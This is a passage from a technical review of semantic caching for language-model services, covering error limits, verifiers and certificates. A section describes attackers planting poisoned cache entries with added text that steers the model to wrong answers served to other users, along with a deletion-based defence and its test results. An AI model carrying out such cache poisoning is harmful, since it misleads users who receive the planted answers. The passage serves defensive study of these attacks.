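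The storage rule may again explain much of this gap. vCache's published algorithm adds a new query to the cache only if the nearest stored answer was wrong, so paraphrases of one question contribute labels to the same entry. Xin and Abouelseoud added every query, which they say matches vCache's own test code. The paraphrases then become separate entries, few of which collect four labels. An operator can't predict vCache's savings from the error limit alone.

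Cui and colleagues share labels among paraphrases and apply the error limit to the whole stream instead of to each query. Their cache served 40% more hits than vCache on the randomly ordered streams and stayed within the limit in all 15 test settings. vCache stayed within the limit in 14 settings, but its error rate reached 1.43 times the limit on a stream sorted by class. Sorting by class violates the assumption that queries are independent.

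### An error limit compared with a certificate

vCache's promise covers wordings that nobody has listed, which is a real advantage over a certificate. Nobody has to write thirty rewordings of each stored question, or decide which edits change its meaning, because the cache learns from the answers.

But the promise limits only the average error rate. Suppose a cache has stored a question about a 20 mg dose. Of the new queries that match the stored question with a similarity of 0.98, one in 200 asks about 200 mg and the rest are harmless rewordings. The stored answer is then right for 99.5% of those queries, so a cache with a 1% error limit can always serve it at that similarity. Everyone who asks about 200 mg gets the answer for 20 mg, even though the error rate stays within the limit. If a pharmacist had put the 200 mg question on the list of meaning-changing edits, software could have found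 the problem before anyone asked.

vCache also doesn't offer stability. Because it chooses randomly and its rule changes as labels arrive, the same wording can get the stored answer at one time and a new one later. A certificate for a fixed threshold guarantees the same decision for every listed rewording each time, as long as the encoder and the stored question stay the same.

When similarity is a poor guide, a stored question can have a negative selective gap, and then no certificate can cover both of its lists. In such cases, vCache's estimate of p is low or uncertain, so it calls the model more often. This costs money but doesn't require a clean separation. An operator could use certificates for a few questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, such as those about doses, and a learned rule for the rest.

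### Reading the text before reusing an answer

A cache stores the text of each question and answer, so it can check them before serving a hit. Xin and Abouelseoud tested a verifier that checks the new query against the stored answer when the similarity is between 0.80 and 0.97. A perfect verifier would have raised the hit rate by up to 21 percentage points for chatbot prompts and 28 for web searches, without more errors than a fixed threshold.

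A small, publicly available model achieved little of this, gaining 0.9 to 3.1 points on the chatbot prompts and doing worse than a fixed threshold on the searches. After training on earlier matches from the same collection, it beat the fixed threshold in all 18 settings across three collections, with largest gains of 6.9, 2.3 and 0.9 points. The verifier would add an estimated 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request. Xin runs a commercial service that sells this kind of verification, though the paper reports where the verification fails.

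One of those failures resembles Frias's repairs. On several years of customer-support messages to one company, training lowered the verifier's AUROC from 0.864 to 0.678. Only 1.0% of the matches in the training period were reusable, compared with 5.2% later. A monitor that tracked this share detected the change, but only partway through the later period.

A large language model may be a better judge, but waiting for it would defeat the purpose of a cache. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, avoid the delay by running the judge after the user has received a reply. If it approves a borderline match, the cache can use the stored answer the next time someone asks. In a check of 100 borderline pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99. In simulations, the method served up to 3.9 times as many requests with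 answers prepared and vetted in advance, but the simulations used the datasets' labels in place of the judge, so this result assumes a judge that always agrees with those labels.

### Entries planted by an attacker

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by submitting a query that resembles a common question but contains extra text that leads the model to a wrong answer. The cache stores that answer and serves it to other people who ask the common question. Stability makes this worse because, if one wording of the question matches the planted entry by a large enough margin, the robust similarity bound guarantees that every declared rewording matches it too.

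The defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity* deletes different parts of the stored question and embeds what is left. Shortening a genuine paraphrase usually makes it less similar to the new query. If deleting a part makes the stored question more similar to the query, an attacker may have added that part.

Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" have the same effect, so the defence also checks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. It compares embeddings and looks for words that the answer repeats. The cache rejects a match and calls the model as usual only if both checks raise a warning.

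The defence doesn't have to find the exact boundary of the added text. If deletion leaves a text whose embedding is within ε of the harmless part's embedding, the measured increase in similarity is too small by at most ε. The proof uses the same inequality as the robust similarity bound.

The paper tested three kinds of attack, with about 800 planted entries each. It set every method to reject about 5% of legitimate matches.

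| Method | Blocked, by kind of attack | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0%, 37.2%, 95.5% | none |
| Language model as judge | 72.3%, 69.5%, 100% | 4.4 seconds |
| Deletion and answer check | 82.0%, 95.6%, 98.2% | 0.02 milliseconds |

The defence is fast because the cache embeds the shortened versions when it stores a question. The results depend somewhat on the encoder, and with three others the defence blocked 70.5% to 79.8% of the hardest kind of attack, compared with 82.0% here. When attackers tailored their entries to the defence, one method got two-thirds of its entries through. But few of those entries still produced the wrong answer, so the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 26.2% without the defence.

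The defence is much less useful against ordinary mistakes, in which the stored question contains no planted text. The paper reports how many hits the defence rejected in a replay of real prompts, and how many of those rejected hits were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong hits among the chatbot prompts, 9% in a set of classification tasks and only 3% among the web searches.
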